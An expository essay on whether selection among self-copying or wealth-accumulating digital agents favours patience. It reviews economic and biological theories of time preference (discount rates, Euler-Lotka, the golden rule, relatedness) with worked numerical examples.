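# Whether competition among digital agents selects for patience

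## What time preference is and how selection can act on it

Time preference is the weight that an agent gives to benefits now relative to benefits later. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), choices between the two became a distinct subject in 1834, when the Scottish economist John Rae tried to explain why some nations accumulate more wealth than others. Biologists reached the subject by asking when an animal should stop growing and start to breed. A program that can copy itself, or that can earn money and reinvest it, also has to split its resources between present use and future growth, and it may compete with programs that split theirs differently. Both literatures bear on the newer question of whether this competition leaves most of the copies, or most of the wealth, with the patient programs.

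Suppose a program rents processors, sells its work, and has 1,000 processor-hours left at the end of the month. It can spend the hours on a calculation that it values for its own sake, or it can sell them and pay for a second copy of itself, which will bring in money next month and the month after. The calculation is consumption, which means using resources in a way that does not add to the agent's later resources or copies. Paying for the copy is investment, which means giving up resources now to obtain more resources or copies later. Consumption need not be selfish or frivolous, since a program that gives its spare hours to a hospital and gets nothing back also consumes them.

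A program that invests everything will outgrow an otherwise identical program that consumes everything. It is harder to determine how much patience a given competition rewards, and whether patience remains an advantage despite theft, bad luck and careless copying. The idea that patience wins such competitions goes back at least to Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* (1997), but it holds only under some conditions.

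### Rates and factors

Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility, where utility is how good an outcome is for the agent. Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, not because of risk or expected wealth. A patient agent has a low rate of pure time preference.

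The discount rate is broader than time preference. It is the rate per unit of time at which a later benefit loses weight in a choice, whatever the reason. The discount factor, δ, expresses the same thing as a weight on next period's benefit relative to this period's. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) defines it so that δ units of utility now are worth as much as one unit next period. The two are related by δ = 1/(1 + discount rate), so a factor of 0.97 corresponds to a rate of about 3.1% per period, and a factor of 0.99 to about 1.0%.

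The gap looks small, but it compounds. In the standard model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, an agent ranks plans by the sum

u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …,

where c is consumption in each period and u is the utility it gives. A benefit 100 periods away keeps 37% of its weight for an agent with a factor of 0.99, and under 5% for an agent with a factor of 0.97. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave in this way. The model spread anyway, and with it the habit of packing every motive for favouring the present into one number.

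An agent's discount rate does not settle what it will do, since the payoff to waiting matters just as much. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) applies a single rule to problems from biology, economics and machine learning. An agent should wait while the reward grows faster than its discount rate, and act when the two rates are equal. If money put into copies grows by 2% a month, a program with a monthly discount rate of 1% should keep investing, at least if an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to it however much it already consumes. A program with a rate of 3% should consume at once. But an observer who sees the second program consume cannot tell whether it discounts heavily or expects poor growth, because either would produce the same behaviour.

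### Four reasons to favour the present

An agent may be impatient in the pure sense, meaning that it would prefer a benefit this month to the same benefit next month even if both were certain and its circumstances were the same in both months.

An agent may also prefer an earlier benefit because the later one might never arrive. If a server's operator has a 2% chance of shutting a program down each month, a program with no impatience at all should still weight next month's benefit by 0.98. Rae saw this in people, and remarked that sailors and soldiers are "prodigals". An experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, which Frederick and colleagues report, shows how large the effect can be. Offered 100 florins now or 110 in a month, 82% of respondents took the money now. Another group chose between a 50% chance of 100 florins now and a 50% chance of 110 in a month, and only 39% preferred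 the earlier option. The delay was the same for both groups, but in the second the immediate sum no longer had the advantage of being certain.

A third motive is the expectation of being richer later. An extra unit of resources is worth less to an agent that already has plenty. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the value of one more unit is one divided by current consumption. A program that expects to consume 5% more next month will therefore value an extra unit then at 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of an extra unit now, even if it has no impatience. The economist Irving Fisher separated pure time preference from this effect by measuring it from the trade an agent would make if its consumption were equal in both periods.

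Finally, an agent may be unable to plan far ahead. Gabaix and Laibson model agents that are perfectly patient but have only noisy estimates of future benefits. A sensible agent adjusts a noisy estimate towards the average for similar events, and adjusts it more when the noise is greater. If distant events are harder to estimate, the agent responds less to them, and so behaves as if it discounted. When the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the agent gives its own estimate a weight of 1/(1 + αt), where α is the variance of the noise at a delay of one period divided by the variance of the true values. With α = 0.1, the estimate for an event ten periods away gets half weight. Better information would remove this kind of discounting. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys acted as if a reward lost 10% of its value every second when faced with an abstract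 choice on a screen, but hardly discounted in a foraging task with the same timing.

Measured discount rates mix the four together, so a high measured rate is weak evidence of impatience. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives a highly uncertain mean of about 0.33 a year for adults, compared with about 0.05 in macroeconomic models. Frederick and colleagues examine one well-known survey with imputed rates of 9% to 60% a year, and conclude that fear of non-payment, inflation and expected wealth might fully explain the answers without any pure time preference.

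This difference matters in practice for selection. Two programs may discount the future equally today, one because it is impatient and the other because its server is unsafe. If both are moved to a safe server, the impatient program keeps consuming while the other starts to invest.

### Selection acts on behaviour, by two routes

Selection favours a trait when its bearers multiply, or gain wealth, faster than others, so that the trait's share grows. Their motives don't matter. Blume and Easley's *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) opens with a passage from the economist Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that which firms survive depends on their realised profits, whatever reasoning or motivation produced those profits. Hanson made the same point in a follow-up message sent the same day as his first, saying that agents need neither lookahead nor awareness as long as their choices end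 up giving weight to future payoffs. His example was children, who spend most of their time learning things that benefit them years later.

Any goal can spread if it leads an agent to invest. One program may aim to have as many copies as possible, another may be saving for a gift to charity in a thousand years, and a third may follow a fixed rule to reinvest 99% of its income without considering the future. If all three invest the same fraction at the same return, they grow at the same pace. Selection therefore favours profitable investment, and saying that it favours patience is shorthand, since patience is one common cause of such investment. A patient agent that never finds anything worth investing in gains no share.

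Success under selection is also relative. Alchian compared the contest to a race that the fastest runner wins even if every runner loafs. Selection can only favour behaviours that are present, so a fairly impatient program may take over a population of very impatient ones.

A trait can gain share if its bearers multiply faster than the rest of the population and their copies inherit it. Timing matters because, in a growing population, a copy made later is a smaller part of the whole. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, find that when risks strike individuals separately, evolution selects a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. Successful replicators may therefore discount the future even without pure impatience.

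A trait can also spread by gaining a larger share of wealth, without any agent being born or dying. The same agents trade year after year, and wealth collects with those whose rules for saving and investing make it grow fastest. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, insist that their models of this process are economic, not biological, and see no clear counterpart in a market to the passing on of genes. However, Norman (2020), in *Market Selection with an Endogenous State*, shows that with logarithmic utility, equal patience and certain limits on how beliefs form, shares of consumption in a market follow the replicator dynamics, the equation evolutionary theorists use to describe how a type spreads when it does better than average.

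Selection through copies requires reliable inheritance, while selection through wealth requires property that stays with its owner. A program that earns money and spends it on running copies is subject to both, and they can favor different lineages. One lineage may have many copies but little wealth, while another has few copies but owns the servers.

### Two savers

A simple case shows how strongly selection through wealth can favor patience. Two savers with logarithmic utility start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.97.

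To find how much each saver should consume, let R be the gross return, so that one unit invested becomes R units next period. Giving up a unit now lowers the saver's utility by 1/c, where c is current consumption. It brings R units next period, each worth 1/c′, where c′ is next period's consumption, and the saver weights this gain by δ. In the best plan the loss and the gain are equal, so 1/c = δR/c′. This gives c′ = δRc, which means consumption grows by the factor δR each period. A saver achieves this by always consuming the fraction 1 − δ of wealth, because the remaining fraction δ then grows by the factor R. The patient saver therefore consumes 1% of its wealth each period and the impatient saver 3%.

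Each period, the patient saver's wealth grows by a factor of 0.99R and the impatient saver's by a factor of 0.97R. The return R cancels out of the ratio, so the patient saver's wealth relative to the impatient saver's grows by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 2.1%, per period.

| Periods | Patient saver's wealth relative to the other's | Patient saver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 55.1% |
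| 50 | 2.77 | 73.5% |
| 100 | 7.70 | 88.5% |
| 200 | 59.3 | 98.3% |

The impatient saver can grow richer even as selection works against it. With a return of 5% per period, its wealth grows more than sixfold in 100 periods while its share of total wealth falls below 12%. It also consumes three times as much as the patient saver at the start, and the patient saver overtakes it in consumption only after 54 periods.

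The result also holds with more than two savers. *Asset Market Dynamics in Equilibrium Models* solves a market with any finite number of agents by assuming logarithmic utility and differing discount factors. Norman's conditions for an efficient market imply the same ratio when beliefs are equal. The curvature of utility changes how fast the patient saver's share grows. Under the saving rule that Tannira and Bettencourt derive, the gap between the two growth rates is the gap between the discount rates divided by a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. That number is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2 for both savers, the patient saver needs 200 periods to reach the share that the table gives for 100.

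The example also assumes that property is secure. If theft or taxes take just an extra 2.02% of the patient saver's invested wealth each period, its whole advantage disappears. Lower returns can also erase the advantage. When the impatient saver earns 5%, the patient one must earn at least 2.9% to keep pace. Within these limits, patience can make up for bad forecasts, as Norman notes, because a patient agent saves more.

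Preferences must also last. If an update resets the patient saver's factor to 0.97 after 34 periods, when it has about two thirds of the wealth, its share stays at two thirds. The process also needs time. After ten periods, the patient saver's share has grown only from half to 55%, a lead that ordinary luck could easily wipe out. The calculation doesn't specify how long a period is.

To judge which time preference a particular competition favours, one can take the questions in this order:

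1. If every copy is exact, which discount rate lets a line of copies grow fastest?
2. If copying is imperfect, how likely is it that the agent that receives a benefit still carries the trait of the agent that paid for it?
3. If selection runs through wealth, who ends up with it when traders differ in accuracy of belief as well as in patience, the two things that economists combine in a "survival index"?
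4. Do risks strike agents one at a time or all together, and how well can the agents forecast?
5. Can rivals take what a patient agent saves?
6. Has selection had enough time, judging by its speed in the human record?
7. Do the answers hold for the agents in question, whether they are hypothetical software copies of human brains or AI agents already in use?

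## Estimating the rate selected among exact copies

An asexual replicator, such as a program that duplicates its own files, copies itself without mixing its traits with another's. If the copying is exact, every copy splits its resources between present and future just as its parent does, so the spread of that habit depends on how fast the whole line grows, regardless of which member does the copying. Selection therefore favours the discount rate at which trading copies now against copies later makes the line grow fastest.

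### How much a later copy counts

Consider all the programs in one line that start up in a given month. Programs that started one month earlier made some of them, programs that started two months earlier made others, and so on. Let l₁ be the chance that a new program survives to the age of one month, and m₁ the number of copies it then makes, with l₂ and m₂ for the age of two months, and so on. If the line grows by a constant factor λ each month, the group that started s months ago was smaller than this month's group by a factor of λˢ. Adding up the copies that all the earlier groups make, and dividing by the size of this month's group, gives

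1 = l₁m₁/λ + l₂m₂/λ² + l₃m₃/λ³ + …

This is the Euler-Lotka equation, which Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, derive in the same way for a species that lives for three periods. In continuous time, with a growth rate r such that λ = eʳ, it becomes

∫₀^∞ e^(−rs) l(s) m(s) ds = 1,

where l(s) is the chance of surviving to age s and m(s) is the rate of copying at that age. In words: take the copies that a new program can expect to make over its life, and discount each one for the time it takes to arrive. The growth rate is the discount rate at which the total is exactly one.

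Suppose a program makes one copy at the age of one month and two at two months, then shuts down, and is never deleted early. The equation is 1 = 1/λ + 2/λ², which gives λ = 2, so the line doubles every month. A second program makes no copies at one month and three at two months. It also makes three copies in its lifetime, but its line grows by a factor of only √3, or about 1.73, a month. After a year the first line has grown roughly 4,096-fold and the second 729-fold. To grow as fast as the first, the second program would have to make four copies at two months, because it needs two extra copies then to make up for the one it didn't make at one month.

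The geneticist R. A. Fisher interpreted the equation as describing a loan (quoted in Collins 2013, *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*). A newborn is lent a life and repays it with offspring, and the population's growth rate, r, is the interest rate at which the expected repayments, discounted to the present, equal the loan. A new copy of a program is an investment in the same sense, and r is its rate of return.

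Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, explains the discounting by how much a copy adds to its line's share of the population. One extra copy in a population of N programs raises that share by about 1/N. If the population grows at the rate r, it contains Ne^(rt) programs after a delay of t. An extra copy made then raises the share by only about 1/(Ne^(rt)), so it counts for e^(−rt) of a copy made now. Once the fastest line makes up nearly the whole population, the line and the population grow at the same rate, so r can be the growth rate of either.

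If programs are deleted at rate d, a program survives a delay of t with probability e^(−dt), so a copy made after the delay counts for e^(−(r+d)t) as much as one made now. The discount rate is therefore r + d, the growth rate plus the death rate, as mentioned earlier. Robson and Samuelson describe this sum as the rate at which an individual that delays a birth falls behind everyone else.

The table shows how many copies a program must expect to make three months from now, if it is still running, to justify giving up one copy today. The growth rates are net of deletions.

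| Population | Deletion rate per month | Copies needed after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every month | none | 8 |
| Doubles every month | 5% | 9.3 |
| Doubles every year | 5% | 1.38 |
| Stationary | 5% | 1.16 |
| Stationary | none | 1 |

Robson and Samuelson show that a more dangerous environment need not raise the discount rate, which is the sum of the line's growth rate r and its deletion rate d. If a line copies itself at a constant rate b at every age, the Euler-Lotka equation reduces to b/(r + d) = 1, so the discount rate equals b. If the deletion rate rises from 5% to 10% a month and the rate of copying stays the same, growth falls by five percentage points and the discount rate does not change. Waiting is riskier, but the rest of the line also grows more slowly in the meantime, and the two effects cancel.

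The answer changes if deletions make room for new copies. In a population that crowding keeps at a constant size, r is zero and a higher deletion rate requires a higher copying rate, so the discount rate rises one for one with the deletion rate. Robson and Robalino rely on this case when they suggest that high mortality and high fertility in a people's distant past would lead to impatience today. The effect of a wave of deletions on the favoured discount rate therefore depends on whether the surviving programs can use the freed space.

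### Why fast growth looks like impatience

A program that cares only about how many descendants it will have in ten years has no pure time preference, since it doesn't matter to it when its copies appear as long as they are there at the end. Suppose its population doubles every month without deletions, and it can have resources for either one copy now or six copies in three months. It would take the one copy, which will have become eight by then. An observer who didn't know the growth rate would conclude that the program discounts the future by at least 60% a month.

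If the population becomes stationary, with a deletion rate of 5% a month, the same program, with the same goal, accepts anything better than 1.16 copies for each one it gives up. It requires the return it could get by copying itself immediately, which is high when the population is growing fast. We should therefore expect patient replicators in a young, expanding population to require a high return.

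A program with a fixed rule would do worse. If it always required eight copies in three months for each copy it invested now, it would keep up during the boom but turn down nearly every good investment once growth stopped. Robson and Robalino make the general point with a population that rarely switches between two environments, each with a different best action. A type that can observe the environment and adjust grows at the best available rate in both, while a type with one fixed action does so in only one. Robson and Robalino conclude that an evolved rate of time preference should respond to conditions. A program that simply aims to have many distant descendants adjusts this way without any extra mechanism, if it can estimate how fast its line could grow.

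Growth always stops eventually. A population that doubled every month for ten years would grow by a factor of about 10³⁶. Robson and Robalino make the same argument about humans, whose average growth factor over 1.8 million years must have been very close to one. In the long run, the population is therefore stationary, so the growth term in the selected rate is zero and only the risk of deletion remains.

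Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, use crowding to explain how selection can favour the fastest-growing line in a population that cannot grow. Each individual can extract less from a more crowded environment, so every way of life has some density at which it only just replaces itself. The way of life with the highest such density wins, because all the others shrink at that density. The winner is usually also the one that grows fastest. The exception is when a line grows faster than its rivals when space is plentiful but more slowly when space is scarce.

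### Property that outlives its owner

The estimate so far assumes that a program's investments are lost when it is deleted. But if a program owns servers and leaves them to its copies, the servers survive its deletion. For property that stays within the lineage, the discount rate is therefore just the growth rate, with nothing added for the risk to any single program.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) models how selection shapes saving in human populations. Each generation lives for one period and invests in the next. Population size depends on the resources available, and the economy is in a "golden age", a steady state in which population and capital grow at the same constant rate. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that give the highest biological fitness under these constraints, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People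 save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest consumption that can be sustained forever. They act as if they were maximizing the sum of each generation's average well-being, without discounting later generations.

Giving each generation equal total weight is equivalent to discounting benefits to individuals at the population growth rate. If a generation of 102 individuals gets the same total weight as an earlier generation of 100, each of its members gets 1/1.02 times the weight of a member of the earlier one. In a stationary population, the discount rate is zero. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate an implied rate for people of between zero and a few per cent a year.

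Equal weights on all generations lead to the golden rule because a lasting gain, however small, eventually outweighs any temporary sacrifice. A line with these weights keeps adding capital until more capital would no longer raise the consumption it can sustain.

### A worked example of the golden rule

Suppose that a copy with k units of capital produces k^0.3 units of output per period, so doubling its capital raises its output by only 23%. Capital wears out at 5% per period, and the population is constant. Consumption here means the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Hansson and Stuart assume that consumption raises the number of offspring, so they use the word more broadly than the earlier definition, under which consumption adds nothing to later copies.

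A lineage that discounts at 5% adds capital until one more unit yields 10% per period, of which 5% covers wear and 5% compensates for the wait. An extra unit yields 0.3k^(−0.7), which equals 10% when k is about 4.8. The golden-rule lineage keeps adding capital until an extra unit yields only the 5% that covers its wear, which happens when k is about 12.9. The table also includes two lineages that save even more.

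| Share of output saved | Capital per copy | Output | Replacement of worn-out capital | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (discounts at 5%) | 4.8 | 1.60 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| 30% (golden rule) | 12.9 | 2.16 | 0.65 | 1.51 |
| 40% | 19.5 | 2.44 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| 50% | 26.8 | 2.68 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

Suppose the first two lineages compete, and a copy needs 1.36 units of consumption per period to replace itself, which keeps a population of 5% discounters at a constant size. A golden-rule lineage that arrives with its capital already built up has 1.51 units per copy, so it grows. As it grows, space and customers become scarcer, and every copy produces less from the same capital. Once output has fallen by about 7% at each level of capital, the golden-rule lineage has 1.36 units per copy and stops growing. The 5% discounters then have about 1.23 units per copy and die out. The surviving population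 is denser than the discounters could have sustained, consistent with Hansson and Stuart's result that the population reaches the maximum.

The same contest eliminates lineages that save more than the golden rule prescribes. The lineage that saves 40% has 50% more capital than the golden-rule lineage and produces 13% more, but its additional spending on replacing worn-out equipment exceeds the extra output, which leaves less for making copies. The lineage that saves half its output ends up behind even the 5% discounters. An agent would choose to save 40% only if it valued later benefits slightly more than present ones, with a discount rate of about −1.25%. Selection here therefore favours an intermediate saving rate. By contrast, in the earlier example of two savers and in many market models, saving more always raises a saver's share, because success is measured by wealth and the return does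 not fall as one saver accumulates.

If the 5% discounters switched to the golden rule and saved 30%, their consumption would immediately fall from 1.36 to 1.12 units and take 24 periods to recover. During that time they would make fewer copies than a rival that had not switched. The table compares lineages that have finished building up their capital, so a contest that ends after ten periods could have the opposite result.

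Collins notes that saving rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule, which counts against the model as a description of people today. This is weaker evidence about exact copies, because humans pass on only half of their genes to each child and have faced risks that strike everyone at once. Robson and Samuelson find that such risks raise the discount rate that selection favours.

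### Does consumption make copies?

Selection favors the golden rule in this model only because consumption increases the number of offspring. Collins (2011), in *Consumption and fitness*, calls this one of the most important assumptions in Hansson and Stuart's paper. He finds it reasonable over the very long run, since consumption can improve health or advertise a person's quality to potential mates. But he describes a rival model by the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, in which parents value both consumption and children, and more of one means less of the other. At a conference, Alan Grafen asked what evolutionary purpose consumption served in such a model. Collins observes that most people in developed countries consume far more than can be justified biologically.

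Robson and Robalino offer a reason why evolved creatures would care about consumption, even though selection depends only on offspring. An individual has too few offspring to learn which choices produce more of them. In their example, one option gives two offspring with a probability of two thirds and one offspring otherwise, and a second option reverses the odds. An individual that tries each once and commits to whichever did better will choose the worse option a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better option avoids this mistake because it reflects the experience of many ancestors. Food and shelter likewise feel valuable because they led to children in the past.

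That argument supports a link between consumption and fitness in the environment where the taste evolved, but the link may not hold when the environment changes. The argument is also weaker for software. A program can count its copies exactly and may be able to run thousands of trials, so it has less need of a taste for anything other than copies. If it does have such tastes, satisfying them may not produce copies.

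In the worked example, the golden-rule lineage has 1.51 units, about 0.15 more than the 5% discounters. It loses this advantage if it uses a tenth of its units for calculations that it values for their own sake while its rival puts everything into copies, and it falls behind if it uses a fifth. A lineage can therefore be perfectly patient, save exactly the right amount and still disappear because it puts too little of the proceeds into copying. Among exact copies, selection favours the greatest sustainable flow of resources into copying, and the golden rule describes how to save for that purpose.

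### How the rate changes with age

The calculations so far give one rate for the whole of a program's life. Chu and colleagues ask how the rate should vary with age. In their model, an organism takes in energy and divides it between reproducing, staying alive and growing. They then find how much extra energy at a later age would make up for a unit lost now, leaving the growth of the line unchanged. For an adult, the discount rate at age a is

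μ(a) + g(a) + r,

where μ(a) is the death rate at that age, r is the growth rate of the population, and g(a) is the rate at which the energy cost of one more birth rises with age. The middle term is their addition to the sum of growth and death rates. Energy is worth less later if it will buy fewer offspring. For a program with a deletion rate of 2% a month in a population growing at 1% a month, the discount rate is 3% if the cost of making a copy stays the same. If the cost rises by 3% a month as the program ages, the rate is 6%. If the program learns to copy itself more cheaply and the cost falls by 3% a month, the rate is zero.

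The formula is quite different before maturity. Many animals, including mammals and birds, start reproducing only after they stop growing. Chu and colleagues find that when a juvenile chooses between energy at two ages before maturity, neither the death rate nor the population's growth rate directly enters the discount rate. The risk of dying between the two ages doesn't favor the earlier energy, because energy at either age is useless unless the juvenile survives to maturity, and shifting energy between those ages doesn't directly change when it reproduces. The discount rate instead depends on the juvenile's own growth, since a larger body gathers more energy and can grow faster still.

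A program that spends its first six months acquiring hardware before it makes any copies is in a similar position. If its hardware grows by 20% a month, a processor in month two is worth 1.2 processors in month three, so the program should discount at 20% a month however dangerous its server is. The danger does affect whether it should start copying earlier.

Faster population growth can even lower the discount rate between a juvenile age and an adult one. Resources that arrive early make an individual larger, which increases its reproduction throughout adult life, while resources that arrive just after maturity increase reproduction immediately. Because fast growth reduces the value of distant births the most, it can reduce the value of the early resources more than that of the later ones.

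Chu and colleagues expect the discount rate to be high at birth, fall until around maturity and then rise with age. The result is theoretical and depends on its assumptions. The early fall requires the returns to growth to diminish as the body approaches its adult size, and the later rise requires death rates and the cost of reproduction to increase with age. Software need not wear out as bodies do. If a mature program's deletion risk and copying costs stay constant, its discount rate does too.

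Transfers between ages can make the discount rate vary less with age. Where a young individual gets a much higher return on resources than an old one, a line gains if the old support the young, until the loss of adult reproduction cancels the gain. In the limiting case, Chu and colleagues find that the discount rate at every age would equal the population's growth rate. They expect real species to fall short of this because fathers are uncertain which children are theirs, parents die while their young still depend on them, and a small body can absorb only so much food at a time. Exact copies that can verify one another's code would not be uncertain about kinship, but a newly started program that cannot yet use more hardware would still be limited in how much it could absorb.

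## Adjusting for imperfect inheritance

Suppose a program saves for a successor that has only an even chance of being a saver too. Half the time, the servers it leaves go to a program that doesn't save, and their earnings do nothing to spread the habit of saving. To break even, saving has to earn twice as much as it would among exact copies. Human parents are in this position because a child gets half its genes from the other parent. Most of the theory on the subject began as an attempt to explain human impatience.

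### A factor of two per generation

Rogers compares three rates at which an individual can trade benefits now for benefits later. Trading at the rate in fitness leaves the spread of the individual's genes unchanged, trading at the rate in preference leaves the individual equally satisfied, and the rate in exchange is what the market offers. He argues that all three must be equal in the long run.

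Suppose a mother can give up an apple today so that her daughter gets some apples a generation later, and that two apples would exactly make up for the lost fitness. Selection works against a mother who demands three, because she turns down trades that would spread her genes, and against one who settles for one and a half, because she accepts trades that make her genes rarer. The mothers who remain are indifferent between one apple now and two for their daughters. If the market return is above two, people save more, and the return falls as capital builds up or the population grows. If it is below two, they save less and the return rises.

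The figure of two comes from relatedness, the chance that the one who receives a benefit carries the same inherited trait as the one who pays for it. Consider a rare gene that inclines mothers to make the trade. A daughter carries it with a probability of one half, since she may have her father's version instead. (If the gene were common, the father might carry it too, but a new trait always starts out rare.) As with exact copies, population growth at a rate ρ also reduces the weight of the daughter's gain, by a factor of e^(−ρT) over a generation of T years. Rogers assumes that mother and daughter are the same age when each consumes, and equally wealthy, so nothing else differs between them. A trade of one apple for b apples then leaves the gene's share unchanged when

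½ × b × e^(−ρT) = 1.

At a yearly interest rate i, the market turns one apple into e^(iT) apples. Putting that in place of b gives

i = (ln 2)/T + ρ.

Rogers uses T = 28.9 years, from the population of Taiwan in 1906, and assumes growth was close to zero for most of human history. The rate is then ln 2 / T, or about 0.693/28.9, which is 2.4% a year. A grandchild's relatedness is only a quarter, but benefits to grandchildren take twice as long to arrive, so the yearly rate is the same.

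The ln 2 is a special case of −ln f, where f is the relatedness between investor and recipient. The term is zero when f is one, which happens if the successor is an exact copy or if the investor lives to collect the return. Rogers criticises Hansson and Stuart for assuming that parents and offspring are genetically identical. That assumption is unrealistic for people but may be accurate for some programs.

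Nobody knows in advance which relatives will be alive to benefit, so Rogers also ran calculations in which a delayed benefit goes to whichever living family member, including the investor, could best use it to spread the investor's genes. With birth rates from nineteenth-century Utah, a 20-year-old woman should discount at about 5.9% a year over the first five years, 5.0% over the next five, 1.2% over the third five, and 0.7% over the fourth, so a benefit 20 years away keeps 53% of its value. Her early rates are high because she will have fewer childbearing years left when the benefit comes. For delays of more than 50 years, the average rate is about 2% at every age, because by then the benefit goes to descendants, and relatedness halves with each generation.

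Life expectancy hardly matters in these calculations. Rogers got nearly the same curve with life expectancies at birth of about 20 and 80 years. If a woman dies, a relative can receive the benefit instead, and in a population of constant size, high mortality requires high fertility. Growiec and Prettner (2025) likewise find that people can hedge the risk of individual death through reproduction, partly or fully depending on the assumptions, but not the risk of human extinction.

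### Two problems with the derivation

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on Rogers's paper, accept his general approach but reject his interest rate. A 20-year-old mother can save money for her newborn daughter to have at 20, and a 30-year-old mother can save money for hers to have at 30. Both are transfers of the kind Rogers analyses, in which the daughter consumes at the age her mother is now. By his formula, the younger mother needs a return of 3.5% a year and the older one 2.3%, but a single market interest rate cannot match both.

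This matters because the formula assumes an interior solution, meaning that the mother transfers some of her resources but not all of them. Her required return equals the market return only in that case. If the market pays too little, she transfers nothing, and we can conclude only that her required return is higher than the market's.

Robson and Szentes show the problem in an example. Their creatures live for up to three periods and have two offspring per couple at each of the ages one, two and three, but they have resources only at age two. A two-year-old divides its one unit of resources between surviving to age three and a gift to its newborns, who invest the gift and use it one period later to stay alive. In equilibrium, parents make these gifts, and the offspring use them at a younger age than their parents were when they gave them. Robson and Szentes then add the option of saving for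 a child until it reaches the parent's present age. Parents don't use this option when savings grow by a factor of less than 2g per period, where g is the population's growth factor. The return that parents require on the gifts they make depends on the factor of two and on how much resources improve survival at each age, so there is no general reason for it to be near 2% a year.

The other objection is to how Rogers values a life. He uses R. A. Fisher's measure, which counts the offspring an individual can still expect, discounted for population growth. This treats all offspring as equal, even if some inherit more than others. In the example, the newborns of a two-year-old receive a gift and those of a three-year-old do not. A plain count therefore overrates a parent's survival to age three compared with a child's survival to age two, and a parent who relied on it would save less for its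 young than selection favours. The correct measure values each kind of newborn by its descendants' share of the distant future population.

Robson and Szentes also criticise Rogers for ignoring the chance that the recipient dies before the benefit arrives. The criticism is correct for his interest-rate formula, but his numerical calculations do include each relative's chance of being alive.

The objections do not change the basic structure of Rogers's theory. An investor shaped by selection still adds up the value of everyone the investment affects, and a relatedness of one half still lowers the value of a benefit to a child. The figure of 2.4% a year applies only in special cases where everything else cancels out.

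### Why sex may increase patience

In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) compare otherwise identical sexual and asexual populations and find that sexual reproduction may make creatures more patient, although it would be natural to expect the opposite.

In the model, each adult receives an income every period and cannot store it. It spends part on its own survival and gives the rest to its newborns, which makes them more likely to survive. In the asexual population, offspring inherit their parent's rule for dividing income. In the sexual population, each child inherits either parent's rule with equal probability, and parents cannot tell which children carry their own.

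Sexual parents give their newborns less and keep more for themselves. On average, half of what a parent gives goes to children who carry the partner's rule, so the parent's rule gains only half as much from the gift. This is the same halving that Rogers describes, but here it does not make the parent favour the present. Suppose an adult could move a little income from this period to the next. Income now helps this period's newborns, whose relatedness is one half, and income next period helps next period's newborns, whose relatedness is also one half. The two halves cancel. The income next period that makes up for one unit lost now is

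(λ/p) × (h/h′),

where λ is the population's growth factor and p is the adult's chance of surviving to the next period. An extra unit of income raises newborn survival by h in this period and by h′ in the next. Relatedness does not appear in the formula.

It does have an indirect effect through p. Sexual adults spend more on themselves, so they are more likely to be alive next period, which makes waiting less risky. Suppose, for illustration, that an adult's survival chance is 90% in an asexual population and 95% in a sexual one, with constant populations and h equal to h′. The asexual adult needs 1.11 units next period to make up for one unit now, and the sexual adult needs 1.05.

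Robson and colleagues derive this for two populations that have both stopped growing. The sexual population is smaller because its parents invest less in their young, and the model assumes that the reduced crowding raises everyone's survival chances by the same proportion, except those of newborns. If newborn survival rises in proportion to parents' gifts, sexual adults must be more patient. Otherwise the ratio h/h′ may differ between the populations and could reverse the result. The researchers also note that couples who stay together may find ways to cooperate and give their children more. They therefore treat the model as a counterexample to the general claim that sex causes impatience, but do not claim that sex always increases patience.

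This leaves a gap between mortality and measured discount rates that Rogers's theory seemed to close. Estimates of yearly mortality among hunter-gatherers run from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, which looks too low to explain those discount rates. Robson and colleagues suggest that rising income explains part of the difference. Hunter-gatherers become more productive until about age 45. If their gifts to newborns rise too, an extra unit given to next year's newborn helps less than one given to this year's, and young adults should favour the present by more than their mortality implies. After 45 the effect reverses, and older adults should appear unusually patient.

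The halving matters for Rogers and cancels for Robson and colleagues because their models involve different trades. In Rogers's model, a mother gives up something she would have used herself (relatedness of one) for something her daughter will use (relatedness of one half). In Robson and colleagues' later model, an adult chooses between helping one child and helping another. Imperfect inheritance therefore reduces the value of passing a benefit to a successor, however long that takes. It works like a discount rate only when a longer wait means the benefit passes through more successors.

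### Hanson's case for patient descendants

In April 1997, Hanson applied these ideas to the distant future in an online discussion. For asexual reproduction, he relied on a model by Blume and Easley in which selection favours very patient investors. For sexual reproduction, he cited a discount factor of two per generation, which he credited to Hansson and Stuart, but their model has no halving, and the result is Rogers's. He then argued that sex would lose its purpose as minds found other ways to exchange information, and that the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should prevail. He expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", where "Bayesians" are those who update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

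Another participant asked whether the difference came from sex, mortality or both. Hanson replied that it was sex, because each child is "only half you". An agent's death does little harm to its lineage if another agent with the same essential traits replaces it. He thought the analysis would be much the same for clones, immortals and agents that design their own offspring.

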